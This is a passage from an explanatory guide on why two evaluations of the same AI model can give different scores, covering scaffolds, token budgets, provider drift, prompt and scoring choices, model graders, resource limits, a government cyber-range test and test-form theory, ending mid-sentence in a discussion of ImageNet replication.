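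These figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the teams that built better scaffolds may also have put more effort into everything else. A scaffold's name also doesn't reliably identify the system that was tested. Three submissions that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold of the same name fixed 198, 277 and 314 problems.

Direct comparisons also show that the scaffold can have a sizeable effect on scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. When only the setting that selects the scaffold changed between runs, GPT-4o's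 score moved by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Each task was tried only once, which created noise of about two tasks, so the true effect could be much smaller.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no effect from replacing METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When a researcher resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Perhaps most of the gain from changing scaffolds comes from replacing a poor one with a competent one, and METR's were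 already competent. The commercial products are also designed for a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present.

Liu and colleagues found that scaffolds don't shift every model's score by the same amount, so an evaluator can't correct for a different scaffold by subtracting a fixed number. Of two scaffolds in their data, one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o.

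Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the consequences for rankings, using 29,923 agent runs that covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Their reliability figure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For complete systems of model and scaffold, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks hardly helps, because even with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

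σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a)

where σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise the figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing with more scaffolds would do more.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that a new scaffold changes models' scores but roughly preserves their ranking. It also argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. This is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' results if the models that change places mostly have similar scores. For the two mathematics teams, scores matter more than ranking, and both sets of results suggest that a change of scaffold could easily produce a four-point gap.

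A new scaffold can also change which skills the items test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Opus 4.6 got its answer by looking at a figure in 3% of runs with Claude Code and in 31% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent. The CORE-Agent runs depended much more on the model's ability to read charts, so even equal scores would not have shown that the two sets of runs tested the same skills.

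### Reasoning effort, budgets and attempts

Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. Epoch AI instead takes a model's highest score across effort levels and providers, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. For a claim about capability, the setting only changes how much of the model's ability is elicited, because the parameters are the same at every level and the model does all the work itself, though high and minimal effort are different products for a customer who will pay for minimal effort.

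A *token budget* limits how much text a model can process on a task. In two studies by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, smaller budgets understated what models could do. In one, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, with budgets of up to 5 million, performance improved by about 22%. In the other study, seven models attacked two simulated computer networks, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

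METR's researcher, by contrast, raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so METR's tasks may have been short enough to complete within the original budget.

An evaluator may have good reasons to keep a token budget low. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It accepts that this understates the models' abilities, because otherwise they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI also found that newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones, so the cap doesn't affect all models equally. Two runs of the same model avoid this problem as long as both use the same cap.

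Extra attempts are harder to classify. If the model makes five attempts and chooses which to submit, it has had more time but has still done all the work itself. If the evaluator instead counts an item as solved when any of the five attempts matches the answer key, the model never has to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model with a 50% chance of solving each item on each independent attempt would then score about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

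### Whether a served model drifts

A provider can change a model without changing its name, and in 2023 researchers disputed whether GPT-4 had got worse in this way. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes by giving 16 models about a hundred short tasks, daily for most models, from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores varied enough for models to swap places in the ranking, but no model's score rose or fell steadily. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the dip, but each model attempted each task only once a day, so the study can't distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation in its replies.

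Measuring ordinary variation between runs requires a model that definitely hasn't changed. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, whose parameters anyone can download, on 25,282 items. Rerunning the identical command changed whether the answer was marked correct on 1.3% of items, and moving the model to different hardware or software changed between 2.4% and 2.8% of the marks. Tiny rounding errors caused these changes, which went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 percentage points. By contrast, quantising the parameters to four bits changed 12.6% of the marks and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

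Kübler and colleagues separate real decline from noise by counting only the items whose mark changed. If the model is no worse, a changed item is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In the mathematics test, 60 items went from right to wrong and 40 went from wrong to right. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence of a decline if the second team set out to look for one. If the team would have been just as interested in an improvement, the probability doubles to 5.7%.

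The number of flips alone is weak evidence that the system changed. A fifth of the marks changed between the two mathematics runs, but Kübler and colleagues got about the same rate from an unchanged model on one benchmark by setting the temperature to 0.3. A significant decline in score doesn't mean that the developer altered the model, either. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers, with everything else constant, and every model's scores differed by provider. Some providers cut replies off below the limit they advertised. In another case, the intermediary service that passed on the requests didn't send the provider the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed the same.

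### What to record

Liu and colleagues could find a single usable model label for only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench submissions. Some entries gave a web address instead of a name, and others used two spellings for the same model. The record below would let a second team identify the system.

| Part of the system | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | The full dated identifier or, for a downloaded model, the exact files and their numerical precision |
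| Provider | The company that ran the model, the interface, any intermediary, and the dates and times of the run |
| System prompt | The full text, as far as the team knows it |
| Filters | The number of refusals, and which model answered each item |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and what it could reach, such as the web |
| Scaffold | The name, version and any modifications, preferably with the code |
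| Reasoning effort | The setting requested and the tokens used, which help to show whether the setting took effect |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, time and steps, and how many items reached them |
| Attempts | The number per item, and how the team chose between them |
| Results | Every reply and its mark, item by item |

The interface is easy to overlook. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point gap on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one most providers offer. The last row makes the coin-toss comparison possible, because two overall percentages don't show which items changed.

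### When the provider does not say

No outside team can fill in the whole table for a commercial model. Harding and Sharadin note that a chatbot's website may not even show that the model has used a search system, and they think such hidden scaffolding seriously hinders evaluation.

Some evaluators get the missing information privately. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement before METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved no changes since GPT-5 that mattered for the risks being studied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. Readers get an informed judgement this way, but they can't check it.

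Without such access, the two mathematics teams can still compare the service. They can report that the product sold under this name scored 70% on one date and 66% on another, which is useful to anyone who relies on it. But they can't conclude from the drop that the model has lost any mathematical ability, because a new filter or a smaller hidden budget could lower the score without changing the parameters.

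The second team can narrow down the cause of the gap by running the first team's exact setup and its own on the same day, alternating between them item by item. If the first team's setup scores about 70% again and the second team's stays near 66%, the gap probably comes from the difference between the setups. If both now score 66%, the service has probably changed since the first run, though chance could account for some of the drop. With an open model, the team can also download the parameters and run them itself, which gives it a reference that no provider can alter.

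## Comparing prompts, scoring and running conditions

Running both setups on the same day can show that the four-point gap comes from a difference between them, but not which one. The two teams could have used different *prompt templates*, the fixed text that surrounds each item, or different worked examples, answer formats, graders or rules for picking the answer out of a reply. If the model works as an agent, they could also have given it different time limits, hardware or starting positions. Any of these differences can change the score, and some also change the abilities a model needs to earn a mark.

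### The prompt template and worked examples

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score in ways that are hard to predict, even when both versions ask for the same thing, as "Solve this problem" and "Find the answer to the question below" do. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, tested a rewritten description in a prompt for intent classification, the task of sorting messages by what the sender wants. The rewrite raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployed model, lowered it by 3.4 points on a second and made no difference on a third. As with scaffolds, no fixed correction will work for every model.

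How a team chose its template also matters. If the first mathematics team tried ten wordings and kept the best, while the second used the harness's default, the first team's extra effort could explain the gap in scores even though both prompts contained the same questions.

Many templates include example questions with answers, which evaluators call "shots". A prompt for the divisor question might first show "How many positive divisors does 12 have? Answer: 6". This example mostly shows the model how to lay out its answer. A longer example might factorise 12 as 2² × 3, add one to each exponent and multiply the results to get 3 × 2 = 6. A model that sees this longer example can apply the method to 360 without already knowing it.

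The reported number of shots isn't always the number of examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* notes that TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, puts six question-and-answer pairs before each item even in its "0-shot" setting.

### The answer format

Changing the answer format had a large effect in an experiment with particle physics software. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, gave 42 deployed models five requests to set up a simulation, each in two formats. In the native format, the model wrote commands in the software's own syntax. In the structured format, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy, and an ordinary program turned them into commands. The physics was the same in both. The models passed 21 of 210 attempts in the native format and 159 of 210 in the structured one, and eleven models went from no passes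 to five out of five.

Syntax doesn't explain all the native failures. When Singh and Vempati examined replies from 17 of the models and set formatting problems aside, every remaining native failure had a wrong or missing value, such as the number of events to simulate. The named fields may have reminded the models what to supply. The experiment can't separate this effect from the others, but a model that fills in a form has less to do than one that writes the whole file.

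Turning open questions into multiple-choice ones has a similar effect. If a model can solve 60% of the items and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. A model could also work backwards from the options, which an open question doesn't allow.

### Extracting the answer

After the model replies, the harness has to find the answer in the reply. In Singh and Vempati's comparison of two formats, the structured scorer ignored any text or formatting marks around the answer, but the native scorer failed replies that contained them. To measure the effect of this difference, Singh and Vempati rescored 85 existing replies in each format under both a strict and a tolerant rule.

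| Format | Passes under the strict rule | Passes under the tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 2 of 85 | 11 of 85 |
| Structured | 20 of 85 | 72 of 85 |

Under the original mismatched scoring rules, the structured format appears to succeed 36 times as often (72 against 2). When the same rule is applied to both formats, it succeeds ten times as often if the rule is strict and between six and seven times as often if it is tolerant, so the mismatch exaggerated a real advantage. Singh and Vempati also found that two native scorers required conventions that the prompts never mentioned, including a particular name for the output folder. They corrected the scorers and rescored all the replies.

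The mathematics teams can make the same check without running the model again if they kept its replies. Suppose the second team's rule accepts only digits, and 20 of its 500 replies gave a correct answer in words. Under the first team's rule, the second run would also score 350, and the gap would disappear.

### Two ways to mark one multiple-choice item

Some scoring methods never read a reply at all. Suppose the divisor question has four options, A. 12, B. 18, C. 24 and D. 36, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model gives every possible next token a probability, perhaps these:

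| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 |
| B | 0.12 |
| A | 0.05 |
| D | 0.03 |
| All others together | 0.20 |

One scoring method compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the correct answer is C and C is the most probable of the four, the model gets the mark, even if it would have written C only one time in five.

The other method lets the model write an answer and then scores it. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model writes "24". This counts as correct only if the scoring rule accepts the text of an option as well as its letter. Comparing letters is more lenient here because it allows only the four options as replies.

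Reading a written answer can also be more lenient, because the model can work through the problem before choosing. A model might give B the highest probability immediately after "Answer:", but if it can write first, it may factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, calculate that it has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors and choose C. Comparing the letters' probabilities would then test whether the model can answer without working, which in mathematics is a different capability from answering with it.

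### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

A public disagreement in 2023 showed how much the scoring method could matter. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper.

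Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the discrepancy to the software. The LLaMA team had adapted the program that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley wrote, while the leaderboard used one from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through a third, Stanford's HELM. All three put five worked examples before each question, but their templates differed slightly, for instance in whether the word "Choices:" came before the options.

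The scoring methods differed more. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM checked whether the model wrote the correct letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_k, it calculated

log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_k)

where each probability takes into account the prompt and the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to get lower totals because every extra token adds a negative number. Evaluators can compensate by dividing by k, but this can change which option wins. An answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.25. An answer of six tokens at 0.7 each has a total of about 0.12. The short answer wins on the total and the long one wins on the average per token.

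The scores of five of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with the EleutherAI harness and lost first place to Falcon-40B. The two weakest models in the table scored higher with it. When they had to choose a letter, they had scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They may have learned some answers but been unable to match them to letters, or the correct options may have read more naturally than the wrong ones.

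The original program and HELM gave nearly the same scores despite using different scoring methods, presumably because the five worked examples had taught the models to answer with a letter. A scoring difference that has little effect in one setup can change the results a great deal in another.

Hugging Face didn't find a single best method. Choosing the method with the highest average score might bring out the most ability, but comparing answer letters restricts the possible answers and may help weak models too much. It also requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models don't always provide.

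Practice has since become more open. Volunteers changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face ran all the models again and published each model's inputs and outputs on its leaderboard. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's centre for research on large AI models (CRFM), introduced a leaderboard that used the same simple prompts for every model and published every prompt and prediction, because other teams' MMLU scores were still hard to compare. Hugging Face has now archived its leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models, and encourages other groups to build open ones.

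### Graders that are themselves models

A written proof has no single correct text, so evaluators often use another language model to judge it. Grynets and colleagues cite research showing that such judges are sensitive to the order and length of answers and favour text they generated. Replacing the judge can therefore change which model scores higher. Grynets and colleagues suggest choosing a judge from a different family of models when comparing vendors.

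A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In one of Grynets and colleagues' tests, a judge assessed code that a model had moved from one database system to another. When it reassessed the same items at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. At that rate, a judge that graded the 500-item mathematics test twice would change about 81 marks. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the score, most would cancel out, leaving a typical net difference of about nine marks (√81), or 1.8 percentage points. A judge that only has to compare a number with an answer key should be much more consistent.

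A mechanical check can instead be too generous. Grynets and colleagues compared 216 pieces of migrated code with the behaviour of a real Oracle database and could show that only 108 were correct. They conclude that a clean install, in which the new code loads without errors, is weak evidence of a correct migration. A run scored by counting clean installs would therefore test something much easier than correct migration.

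Correcting a faulty test also changes scores. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some benchmark instructions demand too much, some graders check too little, and some tasks break when outside software changes. After the fixes, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Scores from before and after the fixes can't be compared directly, though rankings mostly can.

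### Hardware and time limits

When a model only answers questions, different hardware mainly causes the small rounding errors that Kübler and colleagues measured. An agent also needs a computer to work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

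Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the figure fell to 2.1%, but the model's success rate did not change significantly because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

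Beyond three times the recommendation, the extra resources also let the model succeed with approaches that needed a lot of memory. Between that level and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole rise. In total, removing the limit raised the score by 6 points compared with strict enforcement.

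On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore tests whether a model can work with little memory, while a generous one tests whether it can make good use of whatever is available. Anthropic considers both tests legitimate but objects to reporting them as a single score without the settings.

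The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than three points on agentic tests unless the setups are documented and matched. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points even with nothing changed.

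Time limits can affect some models and not others. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and now allows eight hours for every task. Leading models rarely or never run out of time, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The limit therefore makes the benchmark partly a test of speed for Sonnet 5 but hardly affects the leading models. A provider's servers can also slow a model down. Anthropic noticed that success rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it did not measure the effect.

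### Starting conditions in a cyber range

An agent also begins a test with certain files, passwords or network access. A mistake in these starting conditions affected a prominent result in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

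A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models still had no login details. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in. The Astra results therefore show that the models could take over the network from a favourable position, but are weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

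The error affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol only if Sol started without the extra access, and published accounts don't make clear whether it did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* mentions the extra access only for the two Astra models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) attributes it to a fault in the simulated network, so Sol would have had the same access if it ran on the same version. In that case the comparison is fair on this point, and Sol failed despite the advantage. If AISI tested Sol on a version without the fault, the starting position could explain some of the difference in results.

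Time and token limits could matter too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security, so a 12-hour limit would have made at least half of its successful runs fail.

AISI also compares the result with one from April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in, whereas Zero Energy has stronger defences and no such route. Zero Energy's unintended starting position may have made it more like the older ranges, which AISI has described as beginning "at the point of initial network access". Neither range had defenders who responded to the attack.

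Success on the harder range is good evidence that models have improved since April, but it can't show by how much, and AISI can't precisely measure the difference in difficulty. Testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would give a more direct comparison. Access also differed by accident, so AISI plans to run its updated range in two forms, with the model starting outside the network in one and already inside it in the other.

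AISI ran all these tests without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so a failure with the safeguards on would not contradict AISI's finding about the models.

### Sorting the differences

To judge whether a difference between two runs matters, an evaluator can compare what a model had to be able to do to earn a mark in each. If the requirements are the same, both runs test the same capability, though their scores may still differ. If marks change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, such as a crash, the difference adds noise. If one run requires an ability that the other doesn't, or supplies part of the solution, the two runs test different capabilities.

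| Difference between the runs | Usual classification | What the second team can do |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded instruction that asks for the same thing | Capability unchanged | Run both wordings on every item |
| Worked examples that show only the layout | Capability unchanged | Run the items with and without them |
| Worked examples that show the method | Capability changed | Report the scores separately |
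| Named fields in place of a complete file | Capability changed | Report the scores separately |
| A scoring rule that adds a format requirement | Capability changed | Mark the saved replies again under one rule |
| A model grader with unstable verdicts | Noise | Grade the same replies several times |
| Crashes from brief excesses of memory use | Noise | Allow more memory and count the crashes |
| Enough memory for approaches that used to fail | Capability changed | Match the limits or report them with the score |
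| Access to the inside of a network at the start | Capability changed | Test each starting point separately |

The same kind of difference can fall into more than one category, as memory does in Anthropic's experiment. Noise can also lower the average, since a crash can only lower a model's score. The category also depends on the claim being made. If a company needs an assistant that always answers in a fixed format, a strict scoring rule tests part of what the company wants to know.

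Terminal-Bench has built a related rule into its three-part version numbers. When the first number changes, for instance because the tasks or memory limits have changed, evaluators must run the models again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the old replies, and when the third changes, they can keep the old scores. The version number shows how much work an update requires, but not whether the tested capability has changed, because a small increase in memory and a new set of tasks both change the first number.

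If inspection doesn't settle the question, the second mathematics team can restore the first team's settings one at a time and look at which marks change. If the changes nearly cancel out, the setting is probably adding noise. If most of the changes go one way, the team should read those replies. It might find that the model solved the problems but put the answer in the wrong place, or that it needed more room for its working. Settings can also interact, as the worked examples and scoring methods did in the MMLU case, so the team should finish by restoring them all together.

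## Comparing the test items

The two mathematics teams believe they used the same 500 questions. They should check, because a benchmark's items can change while its name stays the same, as Terminal-Bench's did. If both teams kept their files, this takes a few minutes. If the files match, the items can't have caused the four-point gap unless the model was trained on them between the two runs.

The comparison is harder when the items differ, as they would if the second team had written its own. Under the *item-structure* criterion, two sets of items test the same capability if solving them takes the same abilities in similar proportions. The sets should also be about equally difficult. If only the difficulty differs, both sets may still test the same capability, but 70% on one does not mean the same as 70% on the other.

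### Four relations between item sets

Two sets of test items can be identical, one can be a surface rewrite of the other, both can be new samples drawn from the same specification, or they can have different specifications.

| Relation | What might replace "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" | What could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The same question | Nothing in the items |
| Rewritten on the surface | "Ana lists every positive divisor of 504. How many numbers are on her list?" | The familiarity of the wording and the size of the numbers |
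| Newly drawn from one specification | "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5?" | The method and the difficulty |
| Differently specified | "Prove that only square numbers have an odd number of divisors." | The ability that the item tests |

Since 504 is 2³ × 3² × 7, it has the same exponents as 360, and the same calculation gives 24 again. A rewrite this close controls difficulty well but gives little evidence about performance on other problems. Drawing a new problem covers more of the population but leaves some uncertainty about difficulty.

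Whether a change to a test item is superficial depends on which capability the runs are meant to measure. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a word problem doesn't change the arithmetic, but the model now has to ignore that sentence. This matters if the capability is arithmetic, but much less if it is solving problems as people actually write them.

### Parallel, tau-equivalent and congeneric forms

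Examination boards have to write new questions every year, and the theory of educational testing has names for how closely two versions, or *forms*, of a test agree. The theory splits an observed score X into a true score and an error:

X = T + E

For a language model, the true score T is the average score it would get over unlimited repeats of the run, and the error E is the difference between one run's score and that average. Two forms of a test have true scores T₁ and T₂ and errors E₁ and E₂.

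| Type of forms | True scores | Error variances |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | T₂ = T₁ | Var(E₂) = Var(E₁) |
| Tau-equivalent | T₂ = T₁ | May differ |
| Congeneric | T₂ = a + bT₁ | May differ |

These equations have to hold with the same a and b for every model in the population of interest. Suppose three models have true scores of 50%, 70% and 90% on the first form. On a parallel form, they would have the same true scores and equally noisy results. A shorter form with the same mix of items could be tau-equivalent (tau stands for the true score). With 100 items instead of 500, it would have the same true scores but about five times the error variance. On a congeneric form with a = −20 and b = 1.1, the models' true scores would be 35%, 57% and 79%. The models would rank in the same order, but percentages from the two forms can't be compared until one set is converted to the other's scale, which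 testers call equating.

A team can't tell which type of forms it has from one model's scores. Scores of 70% and 66% could come from parallel forms with some noise, or from congeneric forms that differ in difficulty. Even if many models' scores on the two forms fall along a straight line, that doesn't prove the forms measure the same thing. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so their scores on two unrelated tests may rise together.

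### Test blueprints

Test developers try to make forms parallel by writing every form to the same *blueprint*, a table that fixes how many items of each kind the test contains. The recipe for competition problems set the split among topics and the range of solving times. A blueprint would also fix how many problems on each topic fall in each part of that range.

| Topic | 5–10 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 15–20 minutes | Total |
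|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Number theory | 50 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Geometry | 50 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Combinatorics | 50 | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 |

Without it, a second set could meet the recipe's totals and still put all the long problems in geometry.

The mix of topics alone can change a score by several points. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems in algebra, 75% in number theory, 65% in geometry and 60% in combinatorics. On a test with 125 problems from each topic, it should get 350 of 500 right, or 70%. On a test with 50 problems in algebra, 100 in number theory, 100 in geometry and 250 in combinatorics, it should get 40 + 75 + 65 + 150 = 330 right, or 66%, which is four points lower with no change in its ability on any topic.

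Published benchmarks often have a lopsided mix. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test, at the expense of geography, physics and chemistry. They propose a measure called *harmony*, which is high when a benchmark's groups of items are balanced and the model does about equally well on each. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, then

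pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)  and  H = −(1/log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of groups and b depends on how widely the group accuracies are spread. The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and H runs from 0 to 1. With the four topics as groups, the balanced mathematics set has a harmony of 0.97 and the lopsided one 0.78.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested how changing the mix of items affects accuracy. They took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and models from five families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and removed items that were too similar to others, taking more from the less harmonious benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same on the harmonious benchmarks and shifted significantly on the others. A team that runs only part of a benchmark to save money should therefore keep the same mix of items as the full set.

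### Rebuilding ImageNet

Two careful teams can follow the same blueprint or recipe and still produce different tests. The best-documented case comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the object it shows, and for years researchers ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on its test images. By the late 2010s some suspected that developers had tuned their models to those images.

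Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look at grids of 48 photographs and select those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. Images with a low selection frequency are usually confusing or mislabelled, and models classify them less accurately.

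At least ten workers judged each candidate. Recht and colleagues also showed the workers some of the original test images to find out how selection frequencies were distributed in the original set. They then chose ten new images for each type of object to match that distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones did too.

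Every model did worse on the new images. The best fell from 83% to 72%, and drops of 11 to 14 points were typical. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they came from. The first bracket covers tuning to the old test images, the middle one covers a difference between the two populations, and the last covers luck in drawing the new sample. Luck could account for only about one point, since the new set had 10,000 images. Tuning should have helped the latest models most on the old set, so their lead should have shrunk on the new one. Instead it grew slightly, with new accuracy following the line

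new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In the language of test forms, the two sets looked roughly congeneric when they were supposed to be parallel.

They also tried two other ways of choosing images from the same pool:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
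|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images of each type | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. Selection frequency mattered a great deal, but models still lost nearly 12 points on the matched set, which had almost the same average as the original.

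### How matching made the new test harder

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this loss to the matching. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues could only estimate it from about ten people, and they used that estimate to decide which images to keep.

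Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Someone has a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. To find fair coins that "match" the rigged ones, they flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time, which is about one in 1,024. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but when flipped again they land heads only half the time.

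The same thing happens with photographs, but the effect is smaller. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each image has a true selection frequency of either 60% or 90%. The original ImageNet team had already filtered its images, so 80% of them have the 90% frequency, compared with only 20% of the unfiltered candidates from Flickr. Suppose we have one image from each source, each selected by eight of ten workers. A 90% image gets exactly eight votes about 19% of the time, and a 60% image about 12% of the time. Given how common each kind is in each source, the ImageNet image has an 86% chance of being a 90% image, and the Flickr image has only a 29% chance. Their expected true frequencies are about 86% and 69%, although 80% of workers selected each one.

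Matching by the readings therefore pairs clear original images with less clear new ones, time after time. The individual readings are not biased. The bias comes from selecting on them in two populations of different quality. In a simple mathematical model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new test set becomes a mixture:

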